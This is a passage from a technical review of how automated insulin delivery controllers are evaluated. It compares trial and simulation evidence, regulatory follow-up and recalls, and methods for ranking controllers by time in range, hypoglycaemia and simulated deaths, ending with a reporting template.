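Developers need to know whether the algorithm, the link or the user caused an event, because each requires a different correction. Reviewers who don't know which group the person was in could first decide whether an event meets the definition. In a second analysis, a technical team could then look for the cause in the sensor readings, doses and connection records from at least the previous five hours. The report should give both the number of events and their causes, and it should not leave events out of the count because of what caused them.

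Brown and colleagues applied this principle to their glucose measures, which included all sensor data whether or not the loop was active. Graham and colleagues give a narrower summary of a trial in 122 children, saying that no severe lows or DKA occurred while Control-IQ was active. Readers should check what happened when it was inactive. An analysis that excludes events during inactive periods must also exclude the time, or the event rate will be too low.

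### Regulators, faults and recalls

In December 2019, the FDA authorised Control-IQ as the first *interoperable automated glycaemic controller*, a category for dosing software that can work with compatible pumps and sensors from different manufacturers. The software's manufacturer must supply clinical data that represent the intended users, test whether people can operate the system safely, and show that its parts communicate reliably. The FDA can also require studies to look for rare harms after the product goes on sale. The rules set no maximum rate for severe hypoglycaemia, DKA or death, so the FDA can judge the overall evidence sufficient for authorisation even if no trial has measured those rates precisely.

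CLIO was one of these later studies, run under a programme known as Section 522. Graham and colleagues planned for about 1,350 people to complete a year, which they calculated would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference they expected in severe lows. No trial before authorisation came close to that size, which is why regulators rely on follow-up after launch.

Use by people also reveals faults that earlier tests missed. In March 2019, about five months after the last participant joined the Control-IQ trial, the investigators learned of a software error that had been present through months of daily use. It could wrongly stop insulin for several hours, or give an unneeded bolus when delivery restarted. The investigators switched off the automation for 33 people, for a median of 14 days, until an update was ready. Nobody had a serious adverse event.

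A simulation of the dosing algorithm would not reveal faults in other parts of the system. In 2024, for example, Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app because it could crash and restart repeatedly, which drained the pump's battery and could shut the pump down earlier than the user expected. By mid-April, the company had reports of 224 injuries and no deaths.

US manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and the FDA publishes the reports. These reports are a good source of failure scenarios to test. They can't be used to calculate how often such events happen, because many go unreported and the database does not record how many people were using each device. Even the safest system can have the most reports if it has many more users than the others.

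### Systems without meal announcements

There is less evidence for systems that automate more of the work of insulin delivery. The bionic pancreas removes the need to count carbohydrates, but its users still announced three meals a day on average, so its 56 patient-years of data are not evidence for a fully closed loop.

Daly, Boughton and colleagues (2023), in *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes*, tested a system that needs no mealtime doses from the user. In random order, 26 adults spent eight weeks on the closed loop and eight weeks on their usual insulin. While on their usual insulin, they wore a sensor whose readings they could not see, so any gain in TIR combines the effect of automatic dosing with that of visible readings and alarms. The closed-loop periods add up to four patient-years. Even at the rate in the bionic pancreas trial's comparison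 group, 10.8 severe lows per 100 patient-years, we would expect only 0.4 severe lows in that time. Many people with type 2 diabetes also still make some insulin, which gives them protection against DKA that people with type 1 lack.

In the residential camp described earlier, 16 adolescents with type 1 diabetes spent three days each without announcements, or 48 days in total. These studies make it plausible that a fully closed loop can control ordinary glucose levels, but they are far too small to estimate how often it causes an emergency.

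### How well simulations predict the clinic

The developers of the UVA/Padova simulator reported in 2014 that it reproduced the after-meal glucose of 24 people with type 1 diabetes well. This result supports using the simulator for ordinary meals under the supervised conditions in which researchers collect such data, but it only weakly supports using it for emergencies.

TIR in a simulation is a poor predictor of TIR in daily life. Naik and colleagues' controller achieved 92.0% in virtual adults who counted carbohydrate exactly, whereas the AID groups in the three trials above averaged 65% to 71%. The controllers differ, so the gap does not directly measure the simulator's error. But real users miss meals, lose connections and switch the automation off. In the Control-IQ trial, the median participant had the loop running 90% of the time.

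Differences between age groups suggest more clearly what virtual patients leave out. In Screven and colleagues' simulations of Trio, adolescents had 84.1% TIR and children 77.6%. In CLIO, median TIR was almost equal, at 60.9% for ages 14 to 17 and 61.2% for ages 6 to 13. Edris and colleagues suggest that older children lose some of the benefit by missing boluses. A simulation that assumes identical behaviour at every age cannot show this effect. The pooled trials in young people also fit this explanation, as AID raised TIR by 19.7 percentage points at night but only 8.5 by day, when people eat, exercise and may forget boluses.

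Human trials can improve simulations by showing how often faults occur. Control-IQ users reported 137 device problems in 20,286 days, or about 2.5 per patient-year. The bionic pancreas group had 214 episodes of high glucose, or about 3.8 per patient-year. Nearly all came from infusion-set failures, and none progressed to DKA. The Control-IQ trial, which had different reporting rules, recorded 14 episodes of high glucose or ketosis in the same amount of patient time, including one of DKA. An evaluator could simulate infusion-set failures at the frequency from each trial.

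Trials can also identify types of patients that the simulator lacks. Two children using the bionic pancreas had long periods of high glucose while it was delivering the most insulin its algorithms allowed. This was too little for them, so their doctors added long-acting insulin. A simulation won't reveal this problem if none of its virtual patients need that much insulin.

In a better test of agreement, developers would simulate the planned trial, with its meals, interruptions and comparison treatment, and publish the predicted differences in TIR and time below 54 mg/dL before the first participant joins. Accurate predictions would justify some trust in the simulator for similar patients and conditions. Agreement on TIR, however, would not test its predictions of severe hypoglycaemia or deaths.

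## Reporting the trade-offs

The choice between controllers can depend on the rule used to compare their TIR, lows and deaths. Fox and colleagues provide a good test case because they ran seven controllers on the same 30 virtual patients. The table shows six of them. TIR and time below 70 mg/dL are medians over ten-day runs, with the range for the middle half of runs in brackets. The failure counts are calculated from the published percentages of 9,000 runs per controller, which total 246 patient-years.

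| Controller | TIR | Time below 70 mg/dL | Failures | Failures per 100 patient-years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 71.7% (65.9–75.9) | 2.0% (0.3–5.5) | 11 | 4.5 (2.2–8.0) |
| RL from scratch | 72.7% (67.7–76.2) | 0.7% (0.0–1.8) | 6 | 2.4 (0.9–5.3) |
| Transferred RL | 71.9% (66.6–76.2) | 1.0% (0.0–2.5) | 20 | 8.1 (5.0–12.5) |
| Basal-bolus formula, meals announced | 71.1% (62.2–77.9) | 2.6% (0.0–7.2) | 23 | 9.3 (5.9–14.0) |
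| PID, meals announced | 76.5% (70.5–82.0) | 3.2% (0.0–8.8) | 0 | 0 (up to 1.2) |
| RL, meals announced | 77.1% (71.8–83.0) | 0.0% (0.0–0.9) | 0 | 0 (up to 1.2) |

Transferred RL starts from a network trained on another patient. The formula represents a person who counts carbohydrates perfectly. The upper limits for the two results of zero come from the rule of three. All the intervals are too narrow if failures cluster in a few patients.

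Transferred RL has slightly more time in range and half as much time low as PID without announcements, but almost twice as many failures (20 versus 11). A paper that reported only time in range and time low could present it as better in every way. The difference in failures is uncertain, however. If both controllers failed equally often, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The data are consistent with anything from slightly fewer failures than PID to about four times as many.

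Medians also don't show how bad the worst runs were. Fox and colleagues' abstract reports a total of 4,610 days below 70 mg/dL, apparently for the basal-bolus formula. That is 5.1% of the 90,000 days, above the 4% limit, although the formula's median is only 2.6%. The abstract reports 6 days for RL with announcements, which can't be right, because a quarter of that controller's runs spent at least about 0.9% of the time below 70 mg/dL, and those runs alone add up to at least roughly 200 days.

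RL with announcements has the highest TIR and the least time low, and ties for the fewest failures, so it ranks first under any sensible rule. But training from scratch took 16.5 simulated years of data per patient, which nobody could collect before starting treatment. Transferred RL needed a little over two years. If this rules out the two controllers trained from scratch, the choice among the other four depends on the rule.

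### A weighted composite

COGI treats one percentage point of time below range as equal to about 4.7 points of TIR. Leaving out its variability term, which Fox and colleagues' results do not allow anyone to calculate, the score is:

score = TIR − 4.7 × time below 70 mg/dL

Transferred RL scores 67.0, PID 62.4, PID with announcements 61.4 and the formula 58.9. These scores are approximate because they combine medians. An evaluator with the original data should score each run and then average the scores.

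The ranking of the controllers depends on how heavily time low is weighted against TIR. PID with announcements has 4.6 points more TIR than transferred RL, but also 2.2 points more time low. It ranks higher than transferred RL if a point of time low offsets less than 2.1 points of TIR, and lower if it offsets more.

This score also leaves out failures, which are simulated deaths. To include them, the evaluator has to decide how much time in range one failure cancels out. That amount can be stated in years, because one percentage point of TIR over 100 patient-years is one patient-year in range. At COGI's weight for lows, transferred RL stays ahead of PID with announcements only if a failure cancels out less than about 0.7 years in range, or roughly eight months. Against PID without announcements, the limit is 1.3 years.

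A composite score gives a complete ranking and makes it possible to calculate how much of one outcome is traded for another. But most papers omit this calculation, and readers with different priorities cannot work out their own ranking from the total. Publishing the weights at which the top-ranked system changes would solve much of this problem.

### A safety gate, then TIR

A safety gate rejects any controller that exceeds a limit on harm, however high its TIR, then ranks the rest by TIR. Clinicians use the targets for low glucose in the same way. Fox and colleagues used such a gate to choose which version of each network to test, and it sharply reduced failures.

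The result depends on how the evaluator defines the limit on time below 70 mg/dL. If the median must be under 4%, all four controllers pass, and PID with announcements has the highest TIR. If the limit must hold in at least three quarters of runs, only transferred RL passes. If the upper confidence limit for failures must also be below 5 per 100 patient-years, no controller passes, because only PID with announcements meets that requirement and it exceeds the limit on time below 70 mg/dL in too many runs. A composite score cannot show that no controller is acceptable, because it always ranks one first.

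The main weakness of a gate is that a tiny difference can determine whether a system passes. If the limit on median time low were 1%, as for older people, transferred RL would fail by 0.04 percentage points, or 35 seconds a day. A gate also gives no credit for being far below the limit. Because small changes to the limits can decide the winner, the evaluator has to fix them before seeing any results, and should report the distance from each limit as well as pass or fail.

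### Every controller that no other beats

Another approach avoids weights. It drops a controller only if another is at least as good on every outcome and better on at least one. The remaining controllers form the *Pareto front*.

PID and transferred RL both beat the basal-bolus formula on time in range, time in hypoglycaemia and failures, so the formula can be ruled out. That leaves transferred RL, PID and PID with announcements. A patient who fears hypoglycaemia and a parent who cannot watch a child overnight can make different choices among these three.

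This rule cannot hide a loss, but it often fails to identify a single best controller. Adding time above 180 mg/dL as a fourth outcome returns the formula to the list, which then includes all four controllers. The formula's time above 180 mg/dL is 23.9%, lower than PID's 24.7% and transferred RL's 26.6%, and its time low is less than that of PID with announcements. The rule also treats tiny differences as real, such as PID's 0.6-point lead over the formula in TIR, even though the middle half of the formula's runs spans almost 16 points. An evaluator can reduce this problem by repeating the calculation on random resamples of the patients and reporting how often each controller stays on the list.

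### Comparing patients in order of importance

Trials in heart disease often combine deaths and hospital admissions into one outcome. Wang, Ariti and colleagues (2011), in *The win ratio*, criticise the usual method because it counts each patient's first event, which is often the less important one. Their alternative pairs patients from the two groups and compares them on death first. If that does not separate them, the comparison moves to the next outcome on the list:

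win ratio = pairs won by the new treatment ÷ pairs lost

Analysts can match the pairs by risk or compare each patient with every patient in the other group. *Hierarchical composite outcomes in acute ischaemic stroke with large infarct*, a reanalysis of a stroke trial, made 16,000 such comparisons. Adding a procedure to remove the clot won 60.4% of them and lost 37.6%, a ratio of 1.61. Better survival accounted for 15.7 points of the 22.8-percentage-point difference between wins and losses. Diabetes researchers have begun to use the method. *iDiabetes platform*, the protocol for a large trial in Scotland, compares deaths from any cause before measures such as HbA1c and kidney function.

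For an insulin controller, the natural order for comparing outcomes is death, then severe hypoglycaemia or DKA, then TIR. This order is attractive because a small gain in TIR cannot reverse the result for a pair that differed in survival. But when deaths are rare, very few pairs differ in survival. If every run of transferred RL were compared with every run of PID, survival would decide only about 0.34% of pairs. Fox and colleagues do not report severe hypoglycaemia, so TIR would decide nearly all the others. If TIR follows a normal distribution with the published medians and spreads, transferred RL wins about 51% of these. Its overall win ratio is then about 1.03, which puts it ahead of PID despite nearly twice as many deaths.

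The result also depends on the length of the runs. If they lasted a year, with the same failure rates and the same split on TIR, failures would decide about 12% of pairs. The win ratio would fall to about 0.96, which favours PID.

Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023) object in *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* that the win ratio ignores ties and weights each level equally. Both problems are serious here. A pair decided by half a point of TIR counts as much as a pair decided by a death. If failures were the only outcome, transferred RL's win ratio against PID would be 0.55, which doesn't show that more than 99% of pairs tied. The *win odds*, which give half of each tie to each side, would be 0.998, which makes the difference look negligible. Readers need the number of deaths per 100 patient-years to interpret either figure.

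Researchers also have some freedom in choosing the outcomes and their order. *The win ratio in cardiology trials* advises picking outcomes that capture the benefit to patients and give good statistical power. A long list ending in TIR has plenty of power, but mostly to detect differences in TIR. If time below 70 mg/dL came second, it would decide most pairs, because two runs rarely have the same value. Transferred RL would then probably beat PID with announcements, whereas PID with announcements wins when TIR comes right after failures. One advantage of simulation over a trial in people is that the evaluator can pair runs of the same virtual patient with the same meals and sensor errors.

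| Rule | Version | Winner among the four |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | One point of time low offsets 4.7 of TIR | Transferred RL |
| Composite | One point of time low offsets 2 of TIR | PID, meals announced |
| Composite | 4.7 points, and each failure costs one year in range | PID, meals announced |
| Gate | Median time low under 4% | PID, meals announced |
| Gate | Time low under 4% in three quarters of runs | Transferred RL |
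| Gate | As above, with failures shown to be under 5 per 100 patient-years | None |
| No other beats it | TIR, time low, failures | Three remain |
| Hierarchy | Failures, then TIR | PID, meals announced |
| Hierarchy | Failures, then time low, then TIR | Probably transferred RL |

For a safety decision, the evaluator should first exclude controllers that fail set limits on deaths, severe lows and long gaps in insulin. The evaluator can then list every remaining controller that no other beats, and use composite scores to show how the choice depends on the weight given to each measure. The hierarchy is more useful in trials where deaths and severe events are common enough to decide many of the pairwise comparisons.

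### Non-inferiority margins for lows

If a controller raises time in range, researchers often require only that it not make hypoglycaemia much worse. Before the trial, they choose a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest increase in hypoglycaemia they would accept. The controller passes if the upper end of the confidence interval for the increase is below this margin.

The bionic pancreas trial used a non-inferiority margin of 1 percentage point for time below 54 mg/dL. The device would still have passed with a margin of 0.1 points, which is half the comparison group's median.

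Battelino and colleagues say their 3-point threshold for TIR should also guide non-inferiority limits, but they found no agreement on what change in time below range matters. One of the combined outcomes they recommend counts the people whose TIR rises by more than 10 points without time below 54 mg/dL rising by more than 0.5 points. This checks safety in each person, which is better than checking only the average. Still, someone who started at 0.2% could more than triple their time below 54 mg/dL and count as a success.

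Severe events need their own non-inferiority margin. If the true rates are equal, a trial would need about 95 events, or 880 patient-years, in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of more than 50% over a rate of 10.8 severe lows per 100 patient-years. The bionic pancreas trial had 56 patient-years with the device. In simulation, the same test for failures at PID's rate would take about 2,100 patient-years per controller, which is nearly nine times as much as Fox and colleagues ran but computationally feasible.

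The order of testing also matters. To limit false positives, Russell and colleagues tested outcomes in a fixed sequence, starting with HbA1c and then time below 54 mg/dL, and stopped at the first one that missed its criterion. They found no significant difference in time below 70 mg/dL, so they did not test the remaining outcomes. Severe hypoglycaemia was a safety outcome outside the sequence, so the trial could succeed on every outcome it tested before time below 70 mg/dL without ruling out a large increase in severe hypoglycaemia.

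Margins can also add up. If each software update is allowed to add up to 0.1 percentage points to time below 54 mg/dL, the fifth could be 0.5 points worse than the original even if every update passed its test. Developers should therefore compare each new version with the original as well as with the one it replaces.

### What existing standards ask for

*Outcome Measures for Artificial Pancreas Clinical Trials* (Maahs, Buckingham and colleagues, 2016) is the standard closest to this task. Its recommended measures include a basic set of sensor measures, severe hypoglycaemia, DKA, the share of time the closed loop was active and the total daily insulin dose, but do not include death. It also asks researchers to disclose design features meant to improve safety and how much contact staff had with each group. It warns that using the same sensor both to guide the controller and to evaluate its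 performance can bias the results.

*Standardizing Clinically Meaningful Outcome Measures Beyond HbA1c for Type 1 Diabetes* (Agiostratidou, Anhalt and colleagues, 2017) sets out shared definitions of hypoglycaemia, time in range and DKA. Battelino and colleagues add rules for collecting and analysing sensor data, such as reporting night and day separately and keeping all readings in the main analysis. They state that sensor data cannot identify severe hypoglycaemia, so trials have to record it separately. *A Consensus Statement for Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics for Inpatient Clinical Trials* (Spanakis, Cook and colleagues, 2023) provides a separate standard for hospital patients.

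CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of the main guideline for reporting randomised trials, covers AI in any branch of medicine. Its checklist includes the algorithm's version, inputs and outputs, how people work with it, and an analysis of its errors. It does not specify which glucose outcomes to report, and it applies to trials in people rather than simulations. None of these standards sets a threshold for simulated death or explains how to score a simulation that ends early.

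### A reporting template

The last column of this template lists the standard behind each item. Items marked "Inference" go beyond those standards and are based on problems found in the studies already discussed.

| Item | What to report | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Glucose limits and the minimum length of a low | Battelino and colleagues |
| Simulated death | The threshold, and whether patients can eat to treat a low | Inference |
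| Exposure | Patient-years, number of different patients, number of seeds | Inference |
| Benefit | TIR by day and night, with medians and quartiles if skewed | Maahs and colleagues |
| Lows | Time below 70 and below 54 mg/dL separately | Battelino and colleagues |
| Severe lows | Events in people; in simulation, a stated stand-in | Maahs and colleagues; stand-in by inference |
| Deaths | Count, rate and interval, or an upper limit if there were none | Inference |
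| Ketoacidosis | Events in people; in simulation, the longest period with almost no insulin | Maahs and colleagues; stand-in by inference |
| Worst patient | All outcomes for the worst patient as well as the average | Inference |
| Early endings | How many runs stopped early, and whether each measure uses planned or observed time | Inference |
| Inputs | Sensor data, meal information and how the controller uses them | CONSORT-AI |
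| Advantages | Tuning data, training reward, dose limits and access to carbohydrate | Inference |
| Trade-offs | Exchange rates, and the weights at which the winner changes | Inference |

The early-ending rule makes little difference to Fox and colleagues' medians, because even the worst controller failed in only 23 of 9,000 runs. It would matter a great deal for a controller that failed far more often, such as SAC-RNN in the Emerson study.

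### The same template for a human doser

A person who chooses insulin doses should face the same questions as a machine. This is how the template looks for the idealised person in Fox and colleagues' test, the basal-bolus formula:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Simulated death | Glucose below 5 mg/dL, with no eating to treat lows |
| Exposure | 246 patient-years, 30 virtual patients |
| TIR | Median 71.1% |
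| Lows | Median 2.6% below 70 mg/dL, mean apparently 5.1%; no figure for time below 54 |
| Severe lows | No stand-in |
| Deaths | 23, or 9.3 per 100 patient-years (5.9 to 14.0) |
| Ketoacidosis | No stand-in, though background insulin never stops |
| Worst patient | No separate figures for the formula |
| Inputs | Latest sensor reading and exact carbohydrate at every meal |
| Advantages | Perfect counting, but settings from two standard equations |
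| Trade-offs | Loses to PID and transferred RL on all three main outcomes, so no weighting of those three can put it first |

The evaluation's omissions matter as much as its results. The death rate is a poor guide to mortality in real people because the virtual patient never eats to treat hypoglycaemia.

Testing real people on virtual patients would be more informative, but it takes a lot of their time. At five minutes per simulated day, a patient-year takes about 30 hours. Ruling out a failure rate of 5 per 100 patient-years takes 60 patient-years without a failure, or about 1,800 hours, which is roughly a year of full-time work for one person. A study could divide the work among many people, which would also show how much they differ. The report would then have to give results for the worst doser as well as the worst patient, and state each doser's experience, how often they checked glucose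 and whether they had to sleep.

The comparison group in a randomised trial is the better guide to everyday human dosing, provided the investigators report how its members took their insulin. In the bionic pancreas trial, part of that group already used a hybrid closed loop, so its rate of severe lows does not reflect human dosing alone. When Russell and colleagues excluded everyone who had used a hybrid closed loop before the trial, the device's advantage in HbA1c grew from 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points. Applying the same exclusion to severe lows would show more directly how the device compares with people who set their own doses, but the whole trial had only 13 such events, so very few would be left to compare.
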